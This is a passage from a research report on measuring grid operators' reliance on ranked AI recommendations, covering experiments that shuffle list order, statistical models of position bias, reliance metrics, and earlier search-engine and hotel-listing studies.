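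| 3 and 4 | Swap | Reversal | Shuffle | System's order |
| 5 and 6 | Reversal | Shuffle | System's order | Swap |
| 7 and 8 | Shuffle | System's order | Swap | Reversal |

Every operator now sees every case once and each kind of order five times. Two operators see each case in each of the four kinds of order. If cases 6–10 are hard, or operators 3 and 4 are careful, all four kinds of order are affected equally. The organisers should also shuffle the sequence of cases for each operator. Otherwise operators 1 and 2 would see all their reversals in the second half of the session, when they may be tired.

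An organisation that uses only full shuffles can spread them more evenly than chance would. For each case, it draws one random order and rotates it, so five operators see the following lists.

| Operator | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | R | A | B+ | B |
| 2 | R | A | B+ | B | C |
| 3 | A | B+ | B | C | R |
| 4 | B+ | B | C | R | A |
| 5 | B | C | R | A | B+ |

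Each action appears once in every row, but rotation keeps most neighbours together. Here A comes right after R in four of the five lists, and it may look better there than it would after B. Using a new random order for each case stops the same pairing from recurring throughout the test.

The cases used to test a clearly inferior first option should come last, because one absurd list can make an operator suspicious of all the later ones. Half the operators see these cases with the inferior option first, and the other half see them in the system's own order. Lists that are presented as unranked need separate operators or a later session, since anyone who has heard that some lists are random may doubt the rest. The number of operators and cases needed depends on the size of the effect the organisation wants to detect.

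### What to tell the operators

Telling operators in the briefing that the order may change will probably make them read more rows than usual. But operators who aren't told may feel tricked afterwards, and the organisation needs their goodwill for the next test.

A reasonable compromise is to describe the rehearsal truthfully but not mention the reordering. The organisers can tell participants that the session examines how people use the list, that no choice has any real effect, that some features of the display may differ from the live version, and that they will explain the differences at the end. They shouldn't claim that the best option comes first when it doesn't. They can also say what data they will collect, as Wenskovitch and colleagues did with their participant, including button presses, decisions and interview answers.

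Operators should be free to decline, and their individual results should stay out of performance reviews. This is fairer, and it also affects the results, because someone who fears for their job will check every row. The dry run should use a separate system that nobody could mistake for the live one.

### Running the session

Each case should have the same deadline as in real work, because an operator with no deadline and no phone calls has time to read all five rows. The operating manual in the Pacific Northwest study, for example, allowed 15 minutes to correct dangerously low voltage and 30 minutes to correct dangerously high voltage.

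Asking operators to think aloud would explain many of their choices, but describing what they are reading may well lead them to read more of it. Wenskovitch and colleagues chose not to require thinking aloud, to protect the participant's concentration and the measurements of his mental workload. They noted his unprompted remarks and interviewed him after each case.

The log should cover the actions an operator tries out as well as the final choice. In one case with the tool available, the participant used a trial simulation to find a solution that cleared every violation. On the console that stood in for the real grid, he then left out a step he believed was unnecessary, and some violations remained. If the log had recorded only his final action, it would have looked as if he never found the full solution.

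### Did anyone notice?

At the end, the organisers need to find out whether operators noticed the reordering. It is better to ask first whether anything about the tool seemed unusual, then how they thought it arranged the options, and to reveal the change only after that, because asking "Did you notice that we changed the order?" invites people to say yes.

A recognition check is more reliable. The organisers show each operator the 20 lists again and ask which ones looked out of order. In the design above, 15 are permuted and five are not. An operator who picks six of the permuted lists and two of the others has flagged 40% of each group, which is no evidence that they noticed the reordering. If they flag 12 of the permuted lists and none of the others, they clearly noticed it.

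The organisers should report the results both with and without the operators who noticed the reordering. People who read the whole list are more likely to see that its order is odd, so discarding everyone who noticed would over-represent operators who don't read it all.

Operators should be debriefed before their next shift and told that the live tool still uses its normal order. The debrief can also serve as training. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend "mirroring", in which an AI system shows people patterns in their own behaviour to make them aware of their biases. An operator who learns that they took the first row in 17 of 20 cases, whatever was in it, has a specific habit to work on.

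### Three evaluations in grid control

Published evaluations of grid tools show what realistic conditions look like. None of the three described here reports a permuted ordering.

The Pacific Northwest study had the most lifelike setting, a replica control room with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. One participant worked through seven scenarios over three part-days. The tool displayed one recommended procedure at a time, so there was no list to reorder. The participant often ignored it because interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. It also identified locations by number rather than by the names operators use, and recommended cutting off customers' power too readily. Faults like these need fixing before any test of order, because reordering recommendations can't affect people who don't use them.

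AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns in realistic digital environments. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress summary on the European Commission's research site, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Some of the project's software simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the project has procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The public descriptions of the campaigns do not mention changing the order of recommendations. However, the project has tools that would be useful for such a test. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes an interface with AI suggestions that operators can adopt and an event history for later analysis.

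GridOptions, the tool in use at TenneT, would suit a reordering test better than the Pacific Northwest tool because it offers a range of options. Viebahn and colleagues tested it in the control room with one operator at a time. All eight senior operators worked through 11 small tasks with predefined correct steps. These tasks show whether operators can use the interface, but not how they choose between good and bad options. Three operators then did broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. They opened a table of strategies, identified the best one and looked at its effects on individual lines. Sometimes they skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them.

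A dry run could reorder the strategies in that table and leave the rest of the tool unchanged. It would need more pressure than the original test, in which the three operators rated their workload as minimal. It would also be hard to repeat, because those eight operators were the tool's entire user group and would all know about the reordering after one debrief.

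## How are the results turned into a measure of reliance?

A dry run that uses both the system's own order and full shuffles shows how often operators take the first-displayed option in each kind of list. Suppose they take it in 80% of cases when the list follows the system's ranking and in 44% when the order is random (these figures are invented). A simple model can turn any such pair of percentages into an estimate of how often operators choose without looking.

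### A two-part model

In the model, an operator shown a list has probability *p* of taking the first-displayed option without examining it. Otherwise, the operator reads the list and picks the top-ranked option with probability *q*, wherever it appears.

In the system's own order the top-ranked option comes first, so both kinds of behaviour lead to the same row:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.80

This equation has many solutions. Operators who read every list and agree with the system 80% of the time would satisfy it (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.80). So would operators who take the first row without reading the list in 80% of cases and disagree with the system in the rest (*p* = 0.80, *q* = 0).

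Shuffling supplies a second equation. If all five options appear in random order, an operator who reads the list will find their preferred option in the first row one time in five, whichever option it is:

*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.44

This gives 0.8*p* = 0.24, so *p* = 0.30. The first equation then gives *q* = 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. On this estimate, operators take the first row without reading the list in 30% of decisions and agree with the system on about 71% of the lists they do read. For a list of *n* options, *p* = (*n* × *s* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *s* is the share of shuffled lists in which operators take the first row.

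The organisers can also check the model's predictions. In shuffled lists, operators should choose the top-ranked option in 56% of trials. This includes 50% in which they read the list and preferred that option (0.70 × 0.71), and 6% in which they took the first row blindly and the option happened to be there (0.30 × 0.2). Each of the other four rows should get 14% of all choices.

Reversed lists can't replace shuffled lists in this calculation, but they give an upper limit on *p*. If operators take the 80 MW redispatch in 33% of lists that show it first, *p* can be at most 0.33, because some of those operators may have preferred it on its merits.

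*p* is closer to a minimum for the rate of over-reliance than to the rate itself, since an operator who doesn't look will accept every wrong recommendation in the first row. Ines, from the earlier invented example, took 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. If her *p* is 0.30, she took about 30 without looking and another 40 after reading the list. Even if she read every list, she would still accept many wrong recommendations.

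### How precise is the estimate?

For 200 independent shuffled trials, the standard error of the 44% is √(0.44 × 0.56/200), or 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 gives the standard error of *p*, about 0.044. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.21 to 0.39.

The trials are not independent if the same few people produce them. Some operators habitually take the first row and others rarely do, so a second trial from the same person adds less information than a trial from someone new. The within-operator correlation measures this effect. It is 0 if all operators take the first row at the same rate, and 1 if each operator either always or never takes it. Even a correlation of 0.1 here means that operators' individual values of *p* have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

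The correction multiplies the variance by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation, where *m* is the number of trials per operator. With 10 operators doing 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 trials then carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval for *p* widens to about 0.15 to 0.45.

This table shows the interval for other designs, keeping *p* at 0.30 and the correlation at 0.1.

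| Operators | Shuffled trials each | Total trials | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.23 to 0.37 |

The first row matches the earlier design with eight operators and four kinds of order, in which each operator sees only five shuffled lists. That design could reveal a very strong habit but not measure an ordinary one. Recruiting more operators helps more than giving each of them more cases. Ten operators with 100 lists each give a slightly less precise estimate than twenty operators with ten each. With so few operators, even these intervals are a little too narrow. For ten operators, the usual small-sample adjustment widens the interval from 0.15–0.45 to about 0.13–0.47.

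A control room may have fewer than forty operators; GridOptions had only eight users. If an organisation tests all its operators and wants to measure only their reliance, differences between operators add no sampling error, because the sample includes everyone. It needs the wider interval to predict how other operators would behave, including next year's recruits.

An estimate for one person is much rougher. With 20 shuffled lists, an individual's *p* of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.27. That is precise enough to identify someone who took the first row in all 20, but not to rank colleagues.

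### Where the model can go wrong

Operators may read shuffled lists more carefully because the order looks odd. If *p* is 0.40 with the normal order but falls to 0.30 with shuffled lists, the calculation would give 0.30 and understate the habit in normal work. Operators would then choose the top-ranked option in 53% of shuffled trials instead of the predicted 56%. With 200 independent trials of each kind, chance alone can produce a gap of about ten points, so the check would probably miss this difference.

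The check is better at detecting a different reading habit, in which an operator reads from the top and confirms the first action that brings the overloaded line below 92% of its limit. Three of the five actions do so: A, B and B+. This operator will take the first row in 60% of shuffled lists, and the formula will give a *p* of 0.50, although the operator examined every action they confirmed. They will choose A only when it comes before both B and B+, which happens in a third of shuffled trials, whereas the model predicts 60%. Their choices will also fall 60%, 30% and 10% on the first three rows and never on the last two.

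Web users seem to behave more like this operator than like the two-part model. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) reports that a "cascade" model, in which people read downwards and stop at the first worthwhile result, best explained the clicks near the top. The idea that some users click indiscriminately on the first result explained the data poorly. A grid controller choosing among five actions has more reason to read on than someone looking for a web page, but organisers should still look at the choices row by row before they interpret *p*.

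The model also treats *p* as one number, when it may vary between people. An average of 0.30 could come from ten operators who each skip the reading 30% of the time, or from three who always skip it and seven who never do. These call for different remedies, and neither the 56% check nor the average can distinguish them, so the organisers have to compare individual operators. *p* may also vary between cases. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that position bias in web search tends to differ with the kind of information people want, so a *p* measured on routine overloads may be a poor guide to what operators do after a major equipment failure.

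### Separate terms for position and content

A fuller choice model gives each option a value for its content and a bonus for its row. In the standard version, known as a multinomial logit, the chance of choosing an option is

exp(value + row bonus) / the sum of exp(value + row bonus) over all five options

The exponential function, exp, keeps every chance positive, and the division makes the five chances add up to one. The value can depend on anything that might matter to an operator, such as the load on the line, the redispatch and the number of switching actions. Software finds the weights and row bonuses that best fit the recorded choices.

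In the earlier swap example, operators who didn't know about the sticking breaker chose A 80% of the time when it came first and 45% when it came second. If the rest all chose B, the odds of choosing A were 4 to 1 in the first row and 0.82 to 1 in the second. The logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and −0.20. Half their sum, 0.59, is A's advantage over B in content, and half their difference, 0.79, is the advantage of the first row over the second. With no position effect, operators would choose A about 64% of the time. Compared with that case, putting either action first multiplies its odds by about 2.2.

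The same model also estimates how much an action's content affects operators' choices, so the row bonus can be converted into practical units. If one percentage point of load on the line changes an action's value by 0.15, the first row is worth about five points, meaning that operators would, on average, accept that much more load on the line to choose the action at the top. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) used a model of consumer search to make a similar conversion for hotel listings and estimated an average position effect of $2.64.

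If operators can see the system's score, the model can also include a term for it. This helps only if the test includes cases where the score and the other figures point to different actions. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether operators followed the score or the evidence behind it.

This added detail requires more data. Four row bonuses and several weights are a lot to estimate from 200 choices by ten people. The standard logit also handles near-duplicates badly. B+ is the action at B with some redispatch added, so if B+ were removed from the list, most operators who chose it would probably switch to B. The model instead predicts that they would spread across the remaining actions in proportion to each action's existing popularity. More flexible versions fix this and can also give each operator a separate row bonus, but they need still more data.

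### Not looking, or trusting the rank

A large row bonus doesn't show whether operators skip the other rows or read them all and still favour the first because they trust the ranking.

Search engines present the same problem, because people click on results near the top partly for reasons unrelated to their quality. The simplest click model multiplies the chance that the user looks at a row by the chance that the result there is relevant. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, extended it to allow for mistakes that depend on position. In their version, the chance of a click is

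θ × [ε⁺ × γ + ε⁻ × (1 − γ)]

Here θ is the chance that the user looks at the row, and γ is the chance that the result is relevant. Once the user has looked, ε⁺ is the chance that a relevant result seems relevant, and ε⁻ is the chance that an irrelevant one does. Trust in the ranking appears as a higher ε⁻ near the top.

The formula works better for the actions a grid operator opens for a closer look than for the one they finally confirm, because they can open several actions but confirm only one. The table gives invented values for two rows.

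| | First row | Fourth row |
|---|---|---|
| Operator looks at the row (θ) | 100% | 50% |
| Good action seems good (ε⁺) | 90% | 90% |
| Poor action seems good (ε⁻) | 30% | 10% |
| Operator opens a good action | 90% | 45% |
| Operator opens a poor action | 30% | 5% |

Suppose a kind of action is good in 20% of cases. Operators will open it 42% of the time in the first row and 13% in the fourth. Correcting only for whether they looked means dividing by θ, which gives 42% and 26%, so the action still seems better in the first row. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no such reweighting can remove the effect of trust. Reweighting can make up for clicks lost because operators didn't look, but the clicks added by trust have to be subtracted. Their correction first subtracts θε⁻, the rate at which operators click on poor actions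 in that row, and then divides by θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻). In the example, this gives 20% for both rows.

The same formula can cover rows that don't fit on the screen. As *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, these rows have no chance of a click. The formula works less well for people who stop at the first acceptable option, because whether they look at the fourth row depends on what was in the first three. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) point out that estimates based on position alone are inaccurate when people read this way.

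Agarwal and colleagues note that random reordering alone is not enough to estimate the trust terms. They inferred the terms with a statistical algorithm from millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive, far more data than a control room with ten operators can produce. In a dry run, however, reviewers have already judged which options are good, information the search logs lacked. The organisers can therefore measure how often operators open good and poor actions in each row.

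That still leaves three unknowns and two measurements, because how often operators look at a row isn't measured. In the fourth row, operators open 45% of good actions and 5% of poor ones. They may look at the row half the time and judge its actions well, as in the table, or they may look at it 90% of the time and dismiss half of the good actions they see there.

### What eye tracking and opened details add

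Eye tracking can supply that measurement. The trust model came from an eye-tracking study of search. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, people who had examined results of equal expected relevance still clicked more on the higher ones. Without the gaze data, their clicks would have looked the same as those of people who hadn't read down the list. For the overloaded line, a tracker could show whether an operator who confirmed A had looked at the loads in the other four rows. It cannot show whether the operator compared them, since a person can look at a number while thinking about something else.

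A log of which details operators open is cheaper. It misses what they read without opening anything, but it can show at which stage of the decision position has an effect. Ursu studied the travel site Expedia, which showed some customers hotels in random order, and found that position affected which hotels people opened but not which of the opened hotels they booked. A log of bookings alone would not have separated these stages.

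Records of which details operators opened can also test whether the choices that the two-part model treats as "unexamined" really were. In 200 shuffled trials, operators took the first row 88 times. Under the model, about 60 of these choices were blind, and in the other 28 a careful reader's preferred option happened to come first. If operators opened other rows in 80 of the 88 trials, they were not choosing blindly as often as the model predicts, and trust in the first row would be a better explanation.

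### Relying too much or at the wrong times

The two-part model describes what operators respond to, but it doesn't measure the loss from their mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It counts losses from relying on the AI too much or too little separately from losses due to failing to tell good advice from bad.

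The framework requires the operator to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice. It defines the reliance level as the share of cases where the two disagree in which the operator's final decision follows the AI. It counts only disagreements because the operator doesn't have to choose when the initial decision and the advice match.

Suppose a grid operator and an AI assistant disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 cases there is no outage report, and the AI is right in 45. In the other 50 there is an outage report that the AI doesn't have, and it is right in only 15. The operator's final decision follows the AI in 40 of the cases without a report and 20 of the cases with one.

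| Decision-maker | Follows AI, no outage report | Follows AI, outage report | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 60 |
| Makes the best use of the information | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 80 |
| Follows the AI 60 times, in the best cases | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 76 |
| The operator | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 64 |

Always following the AI would give 60 right decisions, and always following the operator's first plan would give 40. The baseline is the higher of the two, 60. An ideal decision-maker who uses the outage reports would get 80 right, so combining the human and the AI could add at most 20 right decisions to the baseline, and the operator adds four.

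The operator follows the AI 60 times, when 50 would be ideal. Even a perfect choice of which 60 recommendations to follow would give only 76 right decisions, so relying too much loses four. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss and express it as a share of the possible gain, here 4/20 or 20%. The remaining gap, from 76 to 64, is the discrimination loss (12/20, or 60%), which arises because the operator followed the AI in the wrong cases. A warning to trust the AI less could recover at most four decisions, while a habit of checking for outage reports could recover the other 12 as well.

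Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations of the advice didn't help. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the lost performance came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement. A rehearsal with cases like that would provide little evidence about whether operators can improve on the system.

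Measuring loss in results also removes the need to set a margin for near-ties, because choosing B instead of A makes the result only slightly worse, while leaving the line overloaded makes it much worse.

The framework defines over-reliance differently from this report. It compares overall rates, so an operator who follows the AI in 25 cases of each kind has exactly the ideal reliance level of 50%. That operator would still follow about 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations, each of which counts as over-reliance in this report. In the framework, those mistakes appear as discrimination loss.

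It is also hard to know what an ideal decision-maker could have worked out. If every case in a dry run is different, there are no similar cases from which to learn when the AI tends to fail. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on ideal performance by treating the right answers in the data as predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. With 20 rehearsed cases, the upper limit reflects little more than hindsight, and the groups would be tiny.

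Their method for estimating uncertainty also needs to change. In their worked example, 200 people each make 20 decisions, and the calculation repeatedly draws random samples from the 4,000 decisions, which treats them all as independent. Sampling people instead, and keeping each person's decisions together, would account for individual habits. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, the intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide.

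### Recent ways of scoring reliance

Researchers still don't agree on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of what appropriate reliance means. The views differ on how to classify an operator who starts with a wrong plan, sees a wrong recommendation and makes a wrong decision. Under the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision, this is over-reliance. Under another, the case is excluded because only cases in which either the first plan or the advice is correct, but not both, are counted. Under the third, which is based on the technology's influence, it is "detrimental reliance". Two error-free studies of the same people could therefore report different rates of over-reliance.

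*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measures calculated from interaction logs. Two of them require only the final decision and the right answer. "Accept-on-wrong" is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, which was 70% for Ines and 20% for Tomas. The "reliance slope" is the share of right recommendations they follow minus accept-on-wrong. Ines followed 94% of the right recommendations, so her slope is about 24 percentage points. Tomas followed all of them, so his is 80. The slope is useful because someone who accepts everything and someone who rejects everything both score zero. It doesn't show which of the two a low-scoring operator resembles, so reviewers should report both shares alongside it.

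Lee also defines regret as the share of cases in which the final decision is wrong although either the person or the AI was right. In the example of 100 disagreements, either the operator or the AI was right each time, so the operator's 36 wrong final decisions give a regret of 36%. But even the ideal decision-maker in that example made 20 mistakes, because the outage reports didn't settle every case. Regret includes those 20, which makes it easier to calculate than the losses in the decision-theoretic framework but harsher on the operator.

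In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) offer a larger set of measures, based on the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first decision, recommendation and final decision. Their automation-bias score compares how often people who start out right accept wrong advice from the AI with how often they reject it. The score is a ratio of odds, so a value above 1 means that people accepted the wrong advice more often than they rejected it. A matching score for "self-anchoring" compares how often people who start out wrong reject right advice with how often they accept it.

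Researchers applied these measures to four medical studies with about 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The automation-bias score was only 0.19, meaning that clinicians gave up a right answer roughly once for every five times they kept it, even though their final decisions agreed with the AI 79% of the time. Self-anchoring was the bigger problem, with a score of 2.0 overall and 6.9 among 12 radiologists reading knee scans. All the clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. The low automation-bias score is therefore weak evidence about operators who see the list from the start.

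Campagner and colleagues also criticise the decision-theoretic framework for counting the acceptance of right advice but not the rejection of wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but it doesn't apply to discrimination loss, which rises both when operators reject right advice and when they accept wrong advice.

The measures differ most in the data they need.

| Measure | Reordered lists | Known right answers | Operator's own first decision |
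|---|---|---|---|
| *p* in the two-part model | Yes | No | No |
| Row bonuses in the choice model | Yes | No | No |
| Accept-on-wrong and reliance slope (Lee) | No | Yes | No |
| Reliance and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automation-bias score (Campagner and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |

Most laboratory studies collect the data needed for the last two rows. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies asked people for a first decision before showing the advice. They also found that 20 of the 22 used novices, so there is little evidence on how these measures perform with trained operators.

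The same dry-run trials can't supply every measure in the table. Asking operators for a first decision before they see the list makes them study the case, which is likely to reduce the habit that *p* measures. An organisation that wants both *p* and the measures that need first decisions can ask one group of operators for first decisions and show another group the list straight away, or it can run the shuffled lists first and ask for first decisions in a later session.

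## What happened when researchers changed the order of ranked lists?

Search engines and travel sites can change the order of a list for some visitors and record what they click. Most experiments with reordered lists therefore come from web search and online shopping, and their participants are students and customers, not trained operators. The experiments are still relevant to the overloaded line because they measure how much more often people choose an option just because it is at the top.

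### Google results, swapped and reversed

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students typed their own queries while a device tracked their eyes. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's normal results. In the second phase, 22 new students each saw one of three versions throughout: the normal order, the top two results swapped, or the whole page (usually ten results) reversed. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of these 22 students had suspected a change. The tracker produced usable recordings for 16 of them, with five or six in each group.

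In the first phase, students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Before they clicked the first result, they had looked at the second only 57% of the time and the third only 30% of the time. The tracker missed some glances, but many of these clicks clearly involved no comparison. But the first result may simply have been better, so the researchers had five other people judge the relevance of each result from its title and extract.

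The table covers the second-phase results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Order of the top two | More relevant result, according to the judges | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Google's own | Equally relevant | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
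| Swapped | Equally relevant | 11 | 3 |

In the swapped lists, the more relevant result got 15 of 16 clicks when it came first and 7 of 17 when it came second. If position made no difference, the two shares would be about the same. By the odds calculation used earlier for the swap of A and B, coming first multiplied a result's odds of being clicked by about 4.6, and being more relevant multiplied them by about 3.2. These figures are fragile, since they would fall to 3.2 and 2.2 if one of the 15 clicks had gone to the other result.

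Joachims and colleagues named this pull towards the top "trust bias" and concluded that users had substantial trust in Google. The journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), concludes only that position influences clicks and offers trust as a conjecture. That reading is safer because students who clicked the first promising result to save time could have produced the same counts. The journal version also gives a p-value of 0.003 for the position effect in both the normal and the swapped lists, but the test treats every results page as independent, even though a handful of students produced them all.

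Reversing the list moved the average row of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had clicked by row alone, and risen to 8.34 if they had tracked down the same results on a reversed page of ten, so it moved about a quarter of the way between the two. Students also looked at more results and clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that students examined the degraded results more closely but still succeeded less often.

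The researchers also reported a "quality bias", meaning that people clicked on worse results when the results near the top were worse. In the journal version, the average clicked result ranked 2.10 in the judges' order with normal lists and 2.45 with reversed ones, where 1 is the most relevant. Joachims and colleagues infer that the quality of the surrounding results affects the choice. But reversal also puts the worst results in the rows that people click most, so position alone could lower the quality of the clicks. To separate the two effects, a test would need to keep an option in the same row and change its neighbours. For the grid, the test might show the action at C first, once above A and B and once above two poor actions.

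The same data show why we can learn so little about an operator from a choice of the first option. Joachims and colleagues calculated that someone who always clicked the first result blindly would appear to prefer the more relevant of the top two in 62.4% of cases. Skipping a result was more informative. When students skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one, the judges agreed with that preference in 88% of cases with normal lists, 80% with swapped lists and 83% with reversed lists. The judges agreed with each other about as often. An operator who skips the first row has probably compared at least two options, although the choice may still be wrong.

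### An imitation of Google in Dublin

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) built an imitation of Google for *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* and paid 30 science undergraduates at University College Dublin to answer 16 computing questions with it. All the students believed they were using Google. Each query returned its results in either normal or reversed order, and the same student could see both orders during the session.

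Google's first result received 70% of first clicks at the top of normal lists and 10% at the bottom of reversed lists. Its tenth result received 2% at the bottom of normal lists and 41% at the top of reversed lists. By the reasoning given earlier for reversed lists, at most 41% of first clicks could have come from people choosing the top row without looking.

The researchers checked whether the ten results were about equally good, which would have made clicking the first one sensible. They gave 14 other students a sample of the lists in random order and asked them to rank the results. The students' average rankings closely matched Google's, so the better results were easy enough to recognise. Some lists did contain several good results, but that would not explain why the tenth result got so many clicks when it was at the top.

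### The repeat with German students

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. They kept the same three orders but used new questions about Hamburg and Germany. This table compares the German shares of first clicks, which are approximate, with those from Dublin.

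| Result and its place on the screen | Dublin | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first result, in the first row | 70% | 80% |
| Google's first result, in the second row | Not tested | 55% |
| Google's first result, in the last row | 10% | 50% |
| Google's tenth result, in the first row | 41% | 10% at most |

The German students found the best result at the bottom of the list far more often. They also looked longer at reordered pages, spending an average of 16.5 seconds per task on a normal results page, 23.4 seconds on a swapped one and 37.6 seconds on a reversed one. In the researchers' statistical analysis, position had more influence than relevance on where people looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked.

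Schultheiß and colleagues describe this as a drop in trust since the original study. It may be, but several other things changed as well:

- Most of the students were studying library and information science or related subjects, and the researchers assume that some had taken courses on web searching.
- The results pages were fixed. A student in Dublin or at Cornell who disliked the top results could type a new query, whereas the German students could only read on.
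- The participants judged the relevance of the results themselves, after each task, whereas the original study used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues see this as an improvement. But people may rate a result more highly because they have just clicked it, which would make relevance look more important than it was.

Neither experiment measured trust directly. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) later wrote in *Misplaced trust?* that people still trust search engines highly, especially Google, and have only limited knowledge of how they work.

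The difference between Dublin and Germany may also reflect the drawback of frequent reversals mentioned earlier. In Germany, students in the reversed group saw ten reversed lists in a row, so they had time to learn that the good results were at the bottom. In Dublin, students saw a mix of normal and reversed lists, so they could not learn this.

### Seeing the best result and not clicking it

The experiments with reversed lists do not show whether people miss good results or see them and pass them over. Guan and Cutrell (2007) addressed this in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank* by moving only the best result, which appeared in row 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. They tracked the eyes of 18 people aged 18 to 50 during 12 searches, half to find a particular website and half to find a piece of information.

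| Row of the best result | Website: looked at it | Website: clicked it | Information: looked at it | Information: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from just 18 searches, so 17% is three people, but the overall pattern is still clear. Many people never saw the best result when it was in the lowest rows. But when it was in row 4 in the searches for information, 16 of the 18 people looked at it and only three clicked it. People clicked the first result 46% of the time on average when the best result was in row 4 or lower.

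Guan and Cutrell suspect that people trusted the ranking so much that they overruled their own judgement. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) gives two possible explanations. People may take a high rank as a sign that a result is trustworthy, or they may save effort by "satisficing", settling for an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth lean towards satisficing, partly because two of them had found the same bias with results presented as plain text lists.

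None of these search experiments included the openly unranked lists described earlier, which would have helped to separate trust from effort.

### Hotels in random order

The largest experiments come from companies that can randomise list order for real customers, as Expedia did in the experiment described earlier. In a later version of the analysis, Ursu puts the average position effect at $1.92, down from $2.64, and notes that estimates made without randomised lists have been higher.

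The Expedia data also show that a fixed order can make position seem to affect whether people book a hotel after clicking on it, even when it doesn't. In Expedia's own order, hotels near the top received more clicks and more bookings per click. In random order, bookings per click were the same at every position. The top hotels in Expedia's order had received more bookings per click because Expedia put the more attractive hotels there.

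Ert and Fleischer (2016), in *Mere Position Effect in Booking Hotels Online*, found that people were more likely to choose hotels at the top and bottom of a list than those in the middle. This is a problem for a dry run that relies on full reversal, because the action at A would move from the top to the bottom, which is also a favoured position. Some operators might then choose A because it came last, and the organisers would wrongly conclude that they had weighed the options. A full shuffle avoids this.

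### People and AI agents choosing songs

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues published a study of herding among AI agents, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They asked 13 AI models to pick four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Others saw only the titles, in a new random order each time, and the researchers used these lists to check for position effects.

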